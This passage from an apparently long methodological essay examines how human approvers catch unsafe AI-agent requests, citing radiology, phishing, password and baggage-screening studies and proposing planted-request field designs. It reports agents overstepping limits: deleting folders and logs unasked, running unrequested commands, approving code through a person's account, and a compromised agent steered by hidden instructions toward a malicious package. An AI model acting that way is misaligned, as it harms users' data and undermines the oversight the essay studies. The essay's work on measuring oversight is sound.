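Evans and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to rarity, which in other research has mostly shifted the threshold. But a threshold shift alone doesn't seem to explain the results. The signal detection formula gives a discriminability of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If only the threshold had moved, a 30% miss rate would have come with about 10% false alarms, not 20%. The 20% comes from just 50 readings of healthy cases, so chance could explain some of the difference, as could lapses of attention in a busy clinic.

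The two settings also differed in much more than the share of cancers. The laboratory readers knew they were in an experiment and that their answers would not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when a real patient seems to be involved. Their argument about stakes is reasonable, but being watched or working in a quiet room can also make people more careful. Evans and colleagues concede that a perfect comparison is impossible. Radiologists would notice at once if half of the clinic's patients had cancer, and a laboratory would have to pay them to read thousands of healthy cases to make cancer as rare as in the clinic.

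Gur and colleagues' *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) found a difference in the opposite direction. Nine radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory, including cases that each had previously read in the clinic. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and they also differed less from one another there. This doesn't directly contradict Evans and colleagues, because performance covered both missed cancers and false alarms. A radiologist can miss more cancers in the clinic and still do better overall by raising fewer false alarms.

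Readers may also have had better information in the clinic. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had ten readers reassess mammograms they had previously reported. The readers tended to do better in the test than in the clinic, possibly because they caught more cancers. The researchers suggest that two earlier studies found the opposite because their readers had computer assistance or extra images only in the clinic. An approval study that leaves out the project's history or the agent's earlier messages could underestimate approvers in the same way, however common its unsafe requests are.

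Soh and colleagues designed each test set to contain ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the same reader had missed, though some sets had fewer than ten misses. This selection is a problem for their result, because readers will tend to do better the second time on cases chosen because they got them wrong, even if neither the reader nor the setting has changed. The same would happen in a laboratory study that replayed requests people had wrongly approved at work.

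The size of these effects should not carry over directly to agent approvals. A tumour can be hard to see, whereas a dangerous command is usually visible in the prompt but it is hard to understand what it would do. Reading mammograms is also the radiologist's job, while an approval prompt interrupts a developer who is trying to do something else. And each mammogram comes from a different patient, while a developer may have seen the same agent behave well for a month. The last two differences suggest that developers' catch rates at work could fall further than radiologists' did in the clinic.

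*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on, whereas in many experiments on sustained attention the signal disappears if people look away. Approval prompts stay on the screen in the same way, which supports the comparison with medical images. People miss rare targets even when they have all the time they want.

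### Keeping participants fresh

Researchers often design studies to prevent the decline in attention and engagement that approvers experience. Li and colleagues built nine scenarios for HAT-Lab but gave each participant only three, because all nine would have taken more than two hours and introduced "attention decay and reduced engagement". Sessions lasted about 40 minutes, including 20 to 25 minutes of tasks.

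Short sessions were sensible for comparing three kinds of warning, because tired participants add noise and some of them quit. But Li and colleagues also present their results as a measure of how susceptible people are to a compromised agent. That susceptibility depends partly on how attention declines over time, and someone may work with an agent all afternoon rather than for 40 minutes.

Longer sessions reproduce the decline in attention but make it harder to interpret. A participant who stops paying attention in the third hour may be tired of approving requests or tired of the study. Developers can take a break or switch to another task, while paid participants have to keep going until the session ends. People could therefore perform worse in a four-hour laboratory session than they do at work, which is the opposite of the usual bias.

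### Paid hours per unsafe decision

The rarity of unsafe requests is the most expensive feature to reproduce, because every harmless request takes up paid time. Suppose a prompt arrives every 30 seconds and a researcher wants to observe 400 decisions on unsafe requests, enough to estimate a catch rate to within about five percentage points if the decisions are independent. The table compares the €9 an hour that HAT-Lab's participants earned with a hypothetical €60 an hour for a professional developer.

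| Share of requests that are unsafe | Paid time per unsafe decision | Hours for 400 decisions | Cost at €9 an hour | Cost at €60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 minute | 7 | €60 | €400 |
| 10% | 5 minutes | 33 | €300 | €2,000 |
| 1% | 50 minutes | 333 | €3,000 | €20,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 hours 20 minutes | 3,333 | €30,000 | €200,000 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, each participant would work for more than a full day to produce one useful answer. In practice, the study would need even more participant time, because researchers learn less from several decisions by the same person than from the same number by different people.

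Li and colleagues paid for about 200 hours and observed 909 attacked tasks, or one every 13 minutes, at about €2 each. If only one of each participant's three tasks had contained an attack, the same money would have bought 303 attacked tasks at about €6 each. The other two tasks per participant would have been the attack-free tasks that the study lacked.

Spreading a study over several days doesn't have to cost much if unsafe requests stay frequent. Vance and colleagues paid each student up to $40, in addition to course credit, so the 102 students they analysed cost at most $4,080. The students made 2,695 decisions about risky apps, at about $1.50 each. If only 1% of the warnings had been risky, they would have made about 72 such decisions in the same three weeks, at $56 each.

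Planting more unsafe requests can save money, but it changes the behaviour under study. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated screening task in which researchers inserted extra fake targets. People found more targets, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and participants got no better at telling targets from the rest. Researchers can instead test a few moderate base rates, such as 50%, 10% and 2%, and estimate the trend, but they would then have to extrapolate to the rates found at work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* used 10% as its low rate and warns that this may have led it to underestimate the effect.

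The decline within a session is much cheaper to check. A researcher could give everyone 100 prompts, which would take 50 minutes at the same pace, and randomly assign each person to see one planted request at either prompt 5 or prompt 95. If the true catch rates are 17% and 5%, about 103 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That comes to 172 paid hours, or about €1,550 at the lower rate and €10,300 at the higher one. A third group could see prompts that keep changing in appearance, and a fourth could take an overnight break before the last ten prompts. Each of these groups would add about 86 hours and help separate habituation and tiredness from the other causes. Detecting smaller differences would take more people.

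Even with any of these designs, most researchers can't afford a study with a base rate of one in a thousand. Evans and colleagues could study rare cancers because the hospital was already paying its radiologists to read the other 99% of the mammograms.

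## Who takes part and what they know

The radiologists in the mammogram studies were experts judging the kind of image they see every day. Most participants in agent studies have never seen the project the agent is changing, and many have never used the agent. An approver's expertise has at least four parts, and a recruit can have some of them without the others. Recruiting "developers" or "professionals", as researchers often do to make up for a shortage of expertise, therefore may not supply all of them.

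### Four ways to know about one command

Suppose a coding agent asks for permission to run "rm -rf uploads".

| Part of expertise | What it tells the approver | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in the domain | The command deletes the folder and everything in it, with no recycle bin | Discriminability |
| Knowledge of this project | The folder holds the only copies of files customers sent, or test images that a script can recreate | Discriminability |
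| Experience with this agent | This agent tends to clear out folders when a test fails | Attention and threshold |
| Security training | A deletion right after the agent read an outside web page may come from a hidden instruction | Threshold, and what the approver looks for |

A senior developer from another company knows exactly what `rm -rf` does but can't tell whether deleting a particular folder would do any harm. The project's owner can tell at once, even if they have to look up what `-rf` means. The developer could find out by opening the folder and checking for a backup, so skill can partly replace project knowledge, but only if the study lets participants inspect the project.

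The effect could be large. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had a discriminability of about 1.3 with a conventional prompt. Suppose a stranger has 1.3 and the owner has 2.0, a figure invented for this example. If both deny 8% of acceptable requests, the stranger catches 46% of unsafe ones and the owner catches 72%.

Participants who are new to an agent may read its prompts more carefully than its owner does, because they haven't yet watched it behave well for a month, but they may also understand less of what they read.

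### Storing passwords, asked and unasked

The best comparison of different kinds of recruits comes from experiments on how programmers store passwords. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues had 40 computer science students write the code that registers new users for an unfinished social network. They told half of the students to store passwords securely and didn't mention security to the other half. A safe program keeps only a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, so that a thief who copies the database can't simply read the passwords. Of the 20 students asked for security, 14 attempted it and 12 succeeded. Two of the other 20 attempted it, and neither succeeded.

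Of the 28 students who stored passwords insecurely, 15 said they would have stored them securely for a real employer. To test this claim, the researchers posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers for what looked like an ordinary job (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew it was research (*On the Ecological Validity of Online Security Developer Studies*, 2020).

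| | Secure when asked | Secure when not asked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 60 points |
| Freelancers who thought the job was real | 13 of 21 (62%) | 4 of 21 (19%) | 43 points |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 15 of 22 (68%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 44 points |

The middle row leaves out one freelancer who suspected a study. In all three groups, asking for security made far more difference than who did the work or whether they believed in the client. But the groups are so small that, among those asked for security, the true difference between students and freelancers could be as large as 30 points in either direction. Danilova and colleagues conclude only that deception had no large effect. They let freelancers apply for the study instead of selecting them, and included a programming framework with built-in password protection. Either change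 could have hidden a loss of effort.

Many of the freelancers who failed had the necessary skill. When the fake start-up asked for secure storage from 18 of those who had delivered insecure code, 12 provided it, typically within about three hours. Others lacked the knowledge. Eight used Base64, a way of rewriting text that anyone can reverse, and one of them said it was "very tough to decrypt". Some of the code counted as secure was still weak. Of the 13 successful freelancers in the group asked for security, five scored only one point out of seven for the quality of their protection.

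Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) review the whole series in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* and report that developers employed by companies did better than both students and freelancers. But the company developers' behaviour, too, depended on whether the instructions mentioned security, and like the students, they did better with the framework that had built-in protection. Because the comparisons between conditions held even though the level of security differed between groups, Naiakshina and colleagues suggest recruiting students to study relative behaviour.

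For approvals, this suggests that a study with students could rank two prompt designs correctly but misjudge the catch rate at work. Even the ranking may not always hold, because storing a password takes skill and security training but hardly any knowledge of the project. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught more unsafe requests when the prompt included the user's restriction and the agent's earlier steps, but a user who wrote that restriction and watched those steps might gain much less from the longer prompt.

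### Testing the "expert's paradox"

In HAT-Lab, the simulated workplace with a compromised agent, experts seemed to be worse than other people at noticing attacks. Li and colleagues report that 6.8% of domain professionals who got the weakest warning noticed attacks, compared with 9.6% of general users. They call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that professionals check the quality of an agent's output but trust the process behind it.

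The groups had 69 professionals and 114 other people, but the percentages match counts of tasks, with three per person (14 of 207 for professionals and 33 of 342 for the others). On those counts, the true difference could range from professionals doing 7.5 points worse to 1.7 points better, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four (p = 0.24). Professionals also did slightly worse with the other two warnings, but combining all three conditions lowers p only to about 0.17. These calculations overstate the precision of the results because they treat each person's three answers as independent. Reliably detecting a gap of this size would take about 1,400 tasks per group, or 470 people doing three tasks each.

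Li and colleagues say the paradox was strongest in the coding tasks. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of general users, which is about three people in a group of this size.

Li and colleagues also classed participants as "professional" if they had advanced IT or coding expertise, whatever the task. Seven of the nine scenarios had nothing to do with code, and a programmer checking a medical report is not a domain expert. They acknowledge that experts in medicine, human resources or finance might behave differently.

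Some of Li and colleagues' other comparisons have stronger statistical support. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed attacks 4.6% of the time, against 10.7% for everyone else (p = 0.003). Those who had, or might have had, a bad experience with AI noticed attacks 9.5% of the time, against 5.0% for those who had not (p = 0.011). These were two of ten factors tested, and if the tests treated each task as independent, the results are less certain than the p-values imply. The second result is still plausible, because people who have seen an agent fail have a kind of expertise that a degree doesn't provide.

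### Working code with a hidden fault

Skill seems to help when it matches the task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks and an agent that wrote the code. Two solutions were correct. Two had a silent defect, meaning they were wrong but passed the automatic checks. The other two failed the checks, and a comment explained the fault. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee a correct program.

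Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they almost had to, because they couldn't submit a solution until it passed. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The main measure was whether participants fixed a defect the researchers had planted. Correct solutions had no such defect, so this measure provides no false denial rate.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The trend was statistically significant (p = 0.041), but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. General experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. Participants' confidence in their solutions was a poor guide to success. They rated it at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect in place.

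Approvers who pay attention can still miss a defect if they don't know what to look for. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did something beyond running the required checks, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have revealed the fault. In five of those 35, they had the revealing result in front of them and did not recognise what it meant. One program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example showed nothing wrong, but a charge followed by an equal refund should have totalled zero and didn't. Someone who had run that company's billing would probably have tried a refund early on.

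People may also pay closer attention after a recent failure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people. The success rate also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. They may have learned to distrust the agent or the study. One participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

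### What developers do besides answering prompts

At work, people also control agents before and after the moment of approval. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Some developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and talked most about reviewing the result afterwards.

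A participant who sees only a series of prompts cannot go back and review the agent's work. If they approve a bad edit, the study records a miss, even though a developer might discard the same edit ten minutes later during review. This difference matters mainly for harm that people can undo, because later review does not bring back a deleted folder or make a leaked password secret again.

Setting limits in advance also changes which requests reach the approver. Suppose an agent proposes 50 blatantly unsafe actions and 50 subtly unsafe ones, and a developer catches 80% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 50% overall. If a list of forbidden commands blocks 40 of the blatant actions, the developer sees only the remaining 60 actions and catches 18, so their catch rate falls to 30%. Yet the list and the developer together stop 58 actions, compared with 50 for the developer alone.

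The interviews also show experienced people taking shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers who read the agent's plan instead of its code, treat passing tests as proof, or trust the agent when the work is beyond their expertise. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another described their understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level". Real approvers can therefore be unfamiliar with part of their own project, and this may become more common as agents write more of the code.

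In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use an agent on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in projects they had already contributed to. The developers sometimes used project knowledge that would be hard to put in a briefing. One realised that tests were failing because they were taking too long. Another doubted the agent's explanation because it seemed to contradict a project maintainer's comment.

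The developers also had reason to worry about commands. In one session, the agent ran tests nobody had asked for and deleted a log the developer was reading. In another, a long series of commands damaged the working environment so badly that the developer abandoned the issue. Kumar and colleagues report that participants stopped the agent early in 61% of responses with terminal commands and 21% of those without. Because they also report that participants stopped it after only 11% of all prompts, the two higher figures must refer to a smaller set of responses. These figures support the idea that commands made people warier, but they don't establish a particular catch rate.

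Kumar and colleagues' participants followed the agent as it worked for 84% of their prompts, whereas Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees said they rarely did so. Most of Kumar and colleagues' participants were new to the agent, and all of them were thinking aloud on a video call with a researcher. The interviewees used agents regularly and were describing their ordinary work from memory. Working on a familiar project evidently doesn't make a session like ordinary work, but we can't tell from these two studies how much of the difference between the groups comes from being watched.

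### Who ends up in the sample

People who take part in a study differ from those who don't. In the fake start-up experiment, Naiakshina and colleagues approached 260 freelancers, and 211 did not take the job. Of these, 63 said they lacked experience with the required tools, so those who accepted were probably more skilled than the rest.

The job description also affected who accepted. At €100, 12 of 18 freelancers took the job when it did not mention security, but only 11 of 31 did when it asked for secure passwords. At €200, 14 of 20 accepted the secure version. Some who declined it at €100 may have doubted their ability to do it. If so, the freelancers who accepted it would have been better at security from the start, and the experiment would exaggerate the effect of asking for security. An approval study advertised as a test of AI safety could attract unusually careful people in the same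 way.

Twenty-six developers declined or ignored Kumar and colleagues' invitation to take part. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that confidentiality agreements and the secrecy of agent projects made developers at other companies reluctant to talk. The companies with the strictest rules may therefore be the hardest to study, and their approvers may be among the most careful.

Researchers then screen the volunteers. Li and colleagues accepted only people whose earlier work on Prolific had an approval rating of at least 98%. This keeps out people who click at random, but it may also favour those who are keen to finish what a researcher asks. Dissanayake and colleagues needed people who could work without prescription glasses, because participants wore eye-tracking glasses. Needing prescription glasses probably has little to do with judging code, but the requirement could matter if it made the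 sample younger.

The people who see approval prompts in real use are a selected group, because some users have already switched the prompts off. Suppose 40 of 100 users are careful and catch 50% of unsafe requests, while the other 60 are careless and catch 5%. A laboratory study that shows prompts to all 100 would find a catch rate of 23%. If 45 of the careless users switch prompts off at work, the remaining users catch 38%. If 30 of the careful users switch them off instead, perhaps because they have set up a secure sandbox, the remaining users catch 11%. The laboratory figure is too low for current approvers in the first case and too high in the second. It could still be right for a company that plans to make prompts compulsory for everyone.

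### Paying for the missing knowledge

Each way of recruiting restores some parts of expertise and leaves others out.

| Recruits | What they bring | What is usually missing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General online workers | Sometimes experience with AI agents | Coding skill, project knowledge, security training | About €6 each for HAT-Lab's 40 minutes |
| Computer science students | Some coding skill | Project knowledge, security training | Often the cheapest programmers to reach |
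| Freelance developers | Coding skill | Project knowledge, often security training | €220 each in the fake start-up experiment, for a job that took about three days |
| Company developers on an assigned task | Coding skill, often some security training | Knowledge of the assigned project | Professional rates, and employers may object |
| Developers on their own project | Coding skill and project knowledge | Experience with the agent, if the researcher chooses it | Professional rates, plus setting up each project |

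For the price of one freelancer, a researcher could recruit about 37 people on the terms Li and colleagues offered. Higher pay also attracts people who can't program. Naiakshina and colleagues tested 16 screening questions on 249 people and recommend six, with time limits. They also suggest considering code reviews, though not as a replacement for programming tasks. In one such study, 44 freelancers each reviewed a piece of code that stored passwords insecurely. The reviews took less time than writing a program and gave similar results on the effect of mentioning security. Reviewing someone else's code is also closer to approving an agent's action.

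None of this gives participants knowledge of the project. Kumar and colleagues' participants had that knowledge, but only three of the 19 had used the agent before. The participants also remotely controlled the researchers' computer, where the projects ran, so a bad command put little that belonged to them at risk. Letting participants use their usual agent would ensure they had experience with it, but agents differ in the prompts they show and the actions they ask about.

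A researcher could isolate the effect of project knowledge by pairing developers who use the same agent. Each would spend an hour approving actions in a copy of their own project and an hour in a copy of their partner's, in random order. Each developer's skill and security training would be the same in both hours, and using copies would keep the stakes low, so a higher catch rate in their own project would come mainly from knowing it. Paying 40 developers €60 an hour would cost €4,800, not counting the work of preparing 40 projects and agreeing with each owner which requests are unsafe.

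## Studying approvals in real use

A developer approving actions in a copy of their own project knows the files but has little to lose. In a field study, the files, deadlines and colleagues are real, but the agent writes the requests, so researchers no longer know which ones are unsafe. Four field designs handle this problem differently.

| Design | What it records | What it can support | Main weakness | Main cost |
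|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Each prompt and its answer | How often and how fast people approve | Nobody knows which requests were unsafe | Little per prompt, but usually only the vendor has the data |
| Incident reports | Harm that somebody noticed and described | The ways in which approval fails | No count of catches or unreported misses | Weeks of reading and labelling |
| Planted requests | Answers to requests that the researcher wrote | A catch rate for those requests | People learn to expect tests | Special software, and staff to deal with false alarms |
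| Long deployments | The same people over weeks or months | How approval changes with experience | Dropout and product updates | Months of staff time |

### Usage logs

A coding agent can record each prompt, the user's answer and the response time without disturbing anyone. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

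An approval rate of 97% is not a miss rate, because it mixes safe and unsafe requests. If p is the base rate, the share of prompts that people deny is

denial rate = p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false denial rate.

Every row of this table gives a denial rate of 3%:

| Base rate | Catch rate | False denial rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 20% | 2.7% |
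| 10% | 30% | 0% |

The approvers in the first two rows would leave almost identical logs, although one stops nine in ten unsafe requests and the other stops none. The catch rate can't exceed 3% divided by the base rate, but this limit is below 100% only if more than 3% of real requests are unsafe. People also deny acceptable requests for ordinary reasons, such as wanting the agent to use a different library.

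Approval rates also leave out actions that never reached a prompt. In June 2026, just under half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and Anthropic considers many of these rules equivalent to allowing any command. Sessions with prompts off have no approver. Suppose approvers stop 40% of unsafe requests in sessions with prompts on, and unsafe requests are equally common in all sessions. If a quarter of sessions had prompts off, approvers would stop 30% of unsafe requests overall, and the rules users had written would lower that further.

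A log may not even show that a person answered. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes a London startup where agents used the accounts of its three engineers. The approvals there let finished code into the product rather than letting an agent run a command, but the records have the same weakness. During two weeks in October, all 263 code changes that went through the approval rule had a valid approval on file. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. Manji, the technical lead, had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

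### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also used its production data to compare harm under manual approval with harm in auto mode, where an automatic check replaces most approval prompts. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

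These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged or how many there were in total. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind. If it flagged 1% of both, serious harm occurred in 63 flagged manual sessions and 24 flagged auto mode sessions. But if it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the counts were 63 and 72, so auto mode had more. The second case would be plausible if, for example, a blocked action made a session more likely to be flagged. Neither case counts harm in unflagged sessions.

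The users were not comparable either. All had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and those in auto mode had presumably chosen it, because Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March and it became generally available only in July. Early adopters may be more skilled or give the agent riskier work. Auto mode sessions may also run longer, which would give the agent more chances to do harm and bias the comparison against auto mode.

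Anthropic also does not report how often human reviewers agreed with the model's grades. It is hard to decide whether a user "explicitly asked" for an action when the user has pressed Yes to it. If the grader sometimes counted that Yes as asking, the 6.3% figure is too low. If it wrongly marked some harmless sessions in both modes as harmful, the true ratio between the modes is larger than reported.

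Even if the 6.3% figure is accurate, it does not measure how often approvers missed harmful actions, because some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from actions that nobody reviewed. In manual mode, a user who has saved a rule for Python programs lets the agent run any Python code without a prompt, whereas auto mode sets such broad rules aside. Anthropic was choosing between two product settings, so it was appropriate to include the saved rules in the comparison. A better study would randomly assign users to the settings, grade a random sample of all their sessions and have people check some of the grades.

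### What browser logs could show

Researchers can calculate a miss rate from logs when nearly every warning is correct. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded responses to 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. The table shows how often users clicked through to the page anyway.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
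| Site may be a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser could not verify the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The list behind the first two warnings produced almost no false alarms, so users who clicked through were nearly always ignoring a real threat. Certificate warnings often appear because a harmless site is set up incorrectly. The 70.2% may therefore include many correct decisions, and researchers can't tell from the logs which decisions were correct and which were careless. Approval prompts resemble certificate warnings because most of the requests are acceptable.

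Akhawe and Felt also show how much a click-through rate depends on which warnings are counted. Firefox remembered a user's exceptions by default, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. In their example, a user turns back from one suspect site but visits another nine times. The same behaviour gives a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. The "don't ask again" option has a similar effect on approval logs. The click-through rate for Firefox's certificate warnings was originally 4.3%, because the count included warnings inside small frames on a page, which users might never have noticed. Counting only full-page warnings raised it to 33.0%.

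Logs provide some evidence of attention. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an unknown certificate issuer but 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. People who ignored the text would have clicked through both at similar rates, unless the two errors tended to occur on different kinds of site. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the kind of site explains the gap, because the type of error made little difference in Firefox, whose main warning did not name the error. An agent's vendor could similarly check whether people take longer to decide on risky commands than on routine ones, or deny risky commands more often.

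The browser data also suggest that laboratory studies can make people look too careless. The Firefox certificate warning with a 33.0% click-through rate in the field was similar to warnings that had rates of 55% to 80% in two earlier laboratory studies. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to continue past the warning. The size of the gap is uncertain because the warnings were not identical and the field figure came from users of a pre-release version who had agreed to share data.

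### Incident reports

Public accounts of accidents include clear cases of harm, which logs usually lack. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, 205 of them from GitHub issue pages. Of the 290, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrated attacks, and 83 were weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

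Failures of user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, which people may turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including six that also involved automatic approval, the prompt contained too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. In many of the 105 reports, nobody reviewed the request at all, so a catch rate would miss these failures because it covers only requests that a person saw.

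The 36% obtained by dividing 105 by 290 is not a miss rate, because people who deny a dangerous command have nothing to report. The same 290 reports could have appeared whether users stopped a thousand such commands or a million. An agent that never asked for permission would generate no reports of a badly worded prompt, however much damage it did.

Publicly reported accidents are also a biased sample. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never noticed. The cases that users never noticed, typically silent password theft, are in the data only because security researchers reported them. Among unreported accidents, the share that users never noticed is presumably much higher.

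In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues tested whether public posts reflect what users experience. They sorted failures described in 163,487 Reddit posts into 23 types, then asked 73 experienced users about them. How often a type appeared in the posts was almost unrelated to how many users had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). For instance, 13 of 16 people had seen an agent flatter or apologise excessively, but such behaviour made up 1.3% of the failures in the posts.

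Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, so the survey figures are rough, which pushes the correlation towards zero. Participants reported whether they had ever experienced a failure, not how often. Still, nothing in the data supports using the number of posts as a substitute for frequency. Participants also considered more severe failures harder to notice, so the worst misses may be the least likely to appear in public.

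Incident reports are more useful as a source of test cases. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the incidents and attacks involved harm outside the project folder. Researchers who planted only requests to delete project files would miss much of what goes wrong.

### Fake threats at airports and fake phishing emails

Planting requests in people's ordinary work gives researchers cases where they know the right answer. Airports have long done this with baggage screeners, using software that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback on their performance. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fake threats.

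When 51 screeners rated 600 of the fake images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners had caught every image with such a problem, their hit rate on the more realistic ones would have been about 82%. Problems were far more common when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%). Similarly, a user could recognize a planted command as fake if it named a folder that doesn't exist or was written in a style the agent never uses.

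Companies run similar tests with fake phishing emails, which try to get employees to click a harmful link or reveal a password. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied 14,733 employees who each received eight such emails over 15 months. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, but 32.1% of employees clicked at least once. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found that 56% of 19,789 healthcare employees failed at least one monthly test in eight months.

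In Ho and colleagues' study, failure rates varied far more with the choice of email than with training. 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about holiday policy. Training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The result of an approval study that plants a single request may therefore depend more on the request than on the approvers. Ho and colleagues sent ten different emails and varied the order between randomly assigned groups, and an approval study would need to vary its requests in a similar way.

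The percentages themselves do not carry over to approvals, because an employee can pass a phishing test by never opening the email. Lain and colleagues had no record of which employees had opened the emails. An approval prompt is much harder to ignore because it holds up the agent until somebody answers.

Testing also changed behaviour in ways the company had not intended. Half of the employees in Lain and colleagues' study saw a training page whenever they fell for a fake email, and they clicked more often than the other half (3,593 clicks against 3,087). In a later survey, 43% of respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. The company also put warnings on some of its fake emails, which cut clicks by almost two thirds. But no real suspicious emails carried these warnings, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

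### Planting a request in live work

A planted request in someone's real project needs more safeguards than one in a test environment. One possible procedure has six steps:

1. Before the study, the researcher asks approvers for consent to receive some harmless test prompts over the next few months, at times they won't know in advance.
2. The researcher and someone who knows the project, but is not taking part, agree which requests would be unsafe there. The researcher then writes tests that fit the project.
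3. At a random moment, a program between the agent and the screen holds back the agent's real request and displays a planted one.
4. The program records the answer and the time taken, runs nothing, and then displays the real request as usual.
5. If an approver starts responding to a supposed attack, for instance by contacting the security team, someone on call tells them immediately that it was a test.
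6. At the end, the researcher shows approvers their planted requests, asks which ones they had suspected, and lets them withdraw their data.

The planted request in the third step has to be a separate prompt with no command attached. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers changed only the displayed text, which was safe because the environment was built for the study. In live work, a Yes to the false text would also approve the real command behind it, which nobody would have read.

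The program must also ignore a "don't ask again" answer, or it could save a rule that later lets a real dangerous command through. It must keep any reason the approver types for a denial out of the agent's instructions, because the agent never made the request. An approver who answers Yes may expect to see a result. Ho and colleagues showed their control group an ordinary "page not found" error, and a failed-command message could do the same here. This message would be another small deception, so the consent form should mention that some results on the screen may be simulated.

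Planting unsafe requests raises their base rate, though a researcher can keep the increase small. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day and one real request in a thousand is unsafe, which makes two unsafe requests in a month of 20 working days. Planting one request a month raises the base rate from 0.1% to 0.15%. Planting one every working day raises it to about 1.1%, more than ten times its natural level, and the developer may start catching more unsafe requests just because they are more common. Planting one a month is closer to ordinary work but produces only one observation per person per month.

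Approvers also learn from the consent form, and from any test they recognise, that a strange request may be fake. Some will deny anything odd, which raises both the catch rate and the false denial rate. Others may approve a real attack because they assume it is another test. The study creates this risk, so the consent form should tell approvers to treat every prompt as real.

Researchers can measure part of this effect by comparing how often people deny the agent's ordinary requests before and after giving consent, though they need permission to use the earlier logs. They can also plant requests that are unusual but acceptable. If approvers deny these as often as the planted unsafe requests, the approvers are either spotting the tests or reacting to anything unfamiliar. The acceptable requests also give researchers a false denial rate, which the hit rate at airports leaves out.

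Some tests will be too disruptive whatever the safeguards. Lain and colleagues' partner company cancelled a planned fake fraud email in the chief executive's name because it caused confusion among staff. A planted request to wipe a production database could have a similar effect if the approver raises the alarm before anyone can explain that it is a test.

### Deployments lasting weeks

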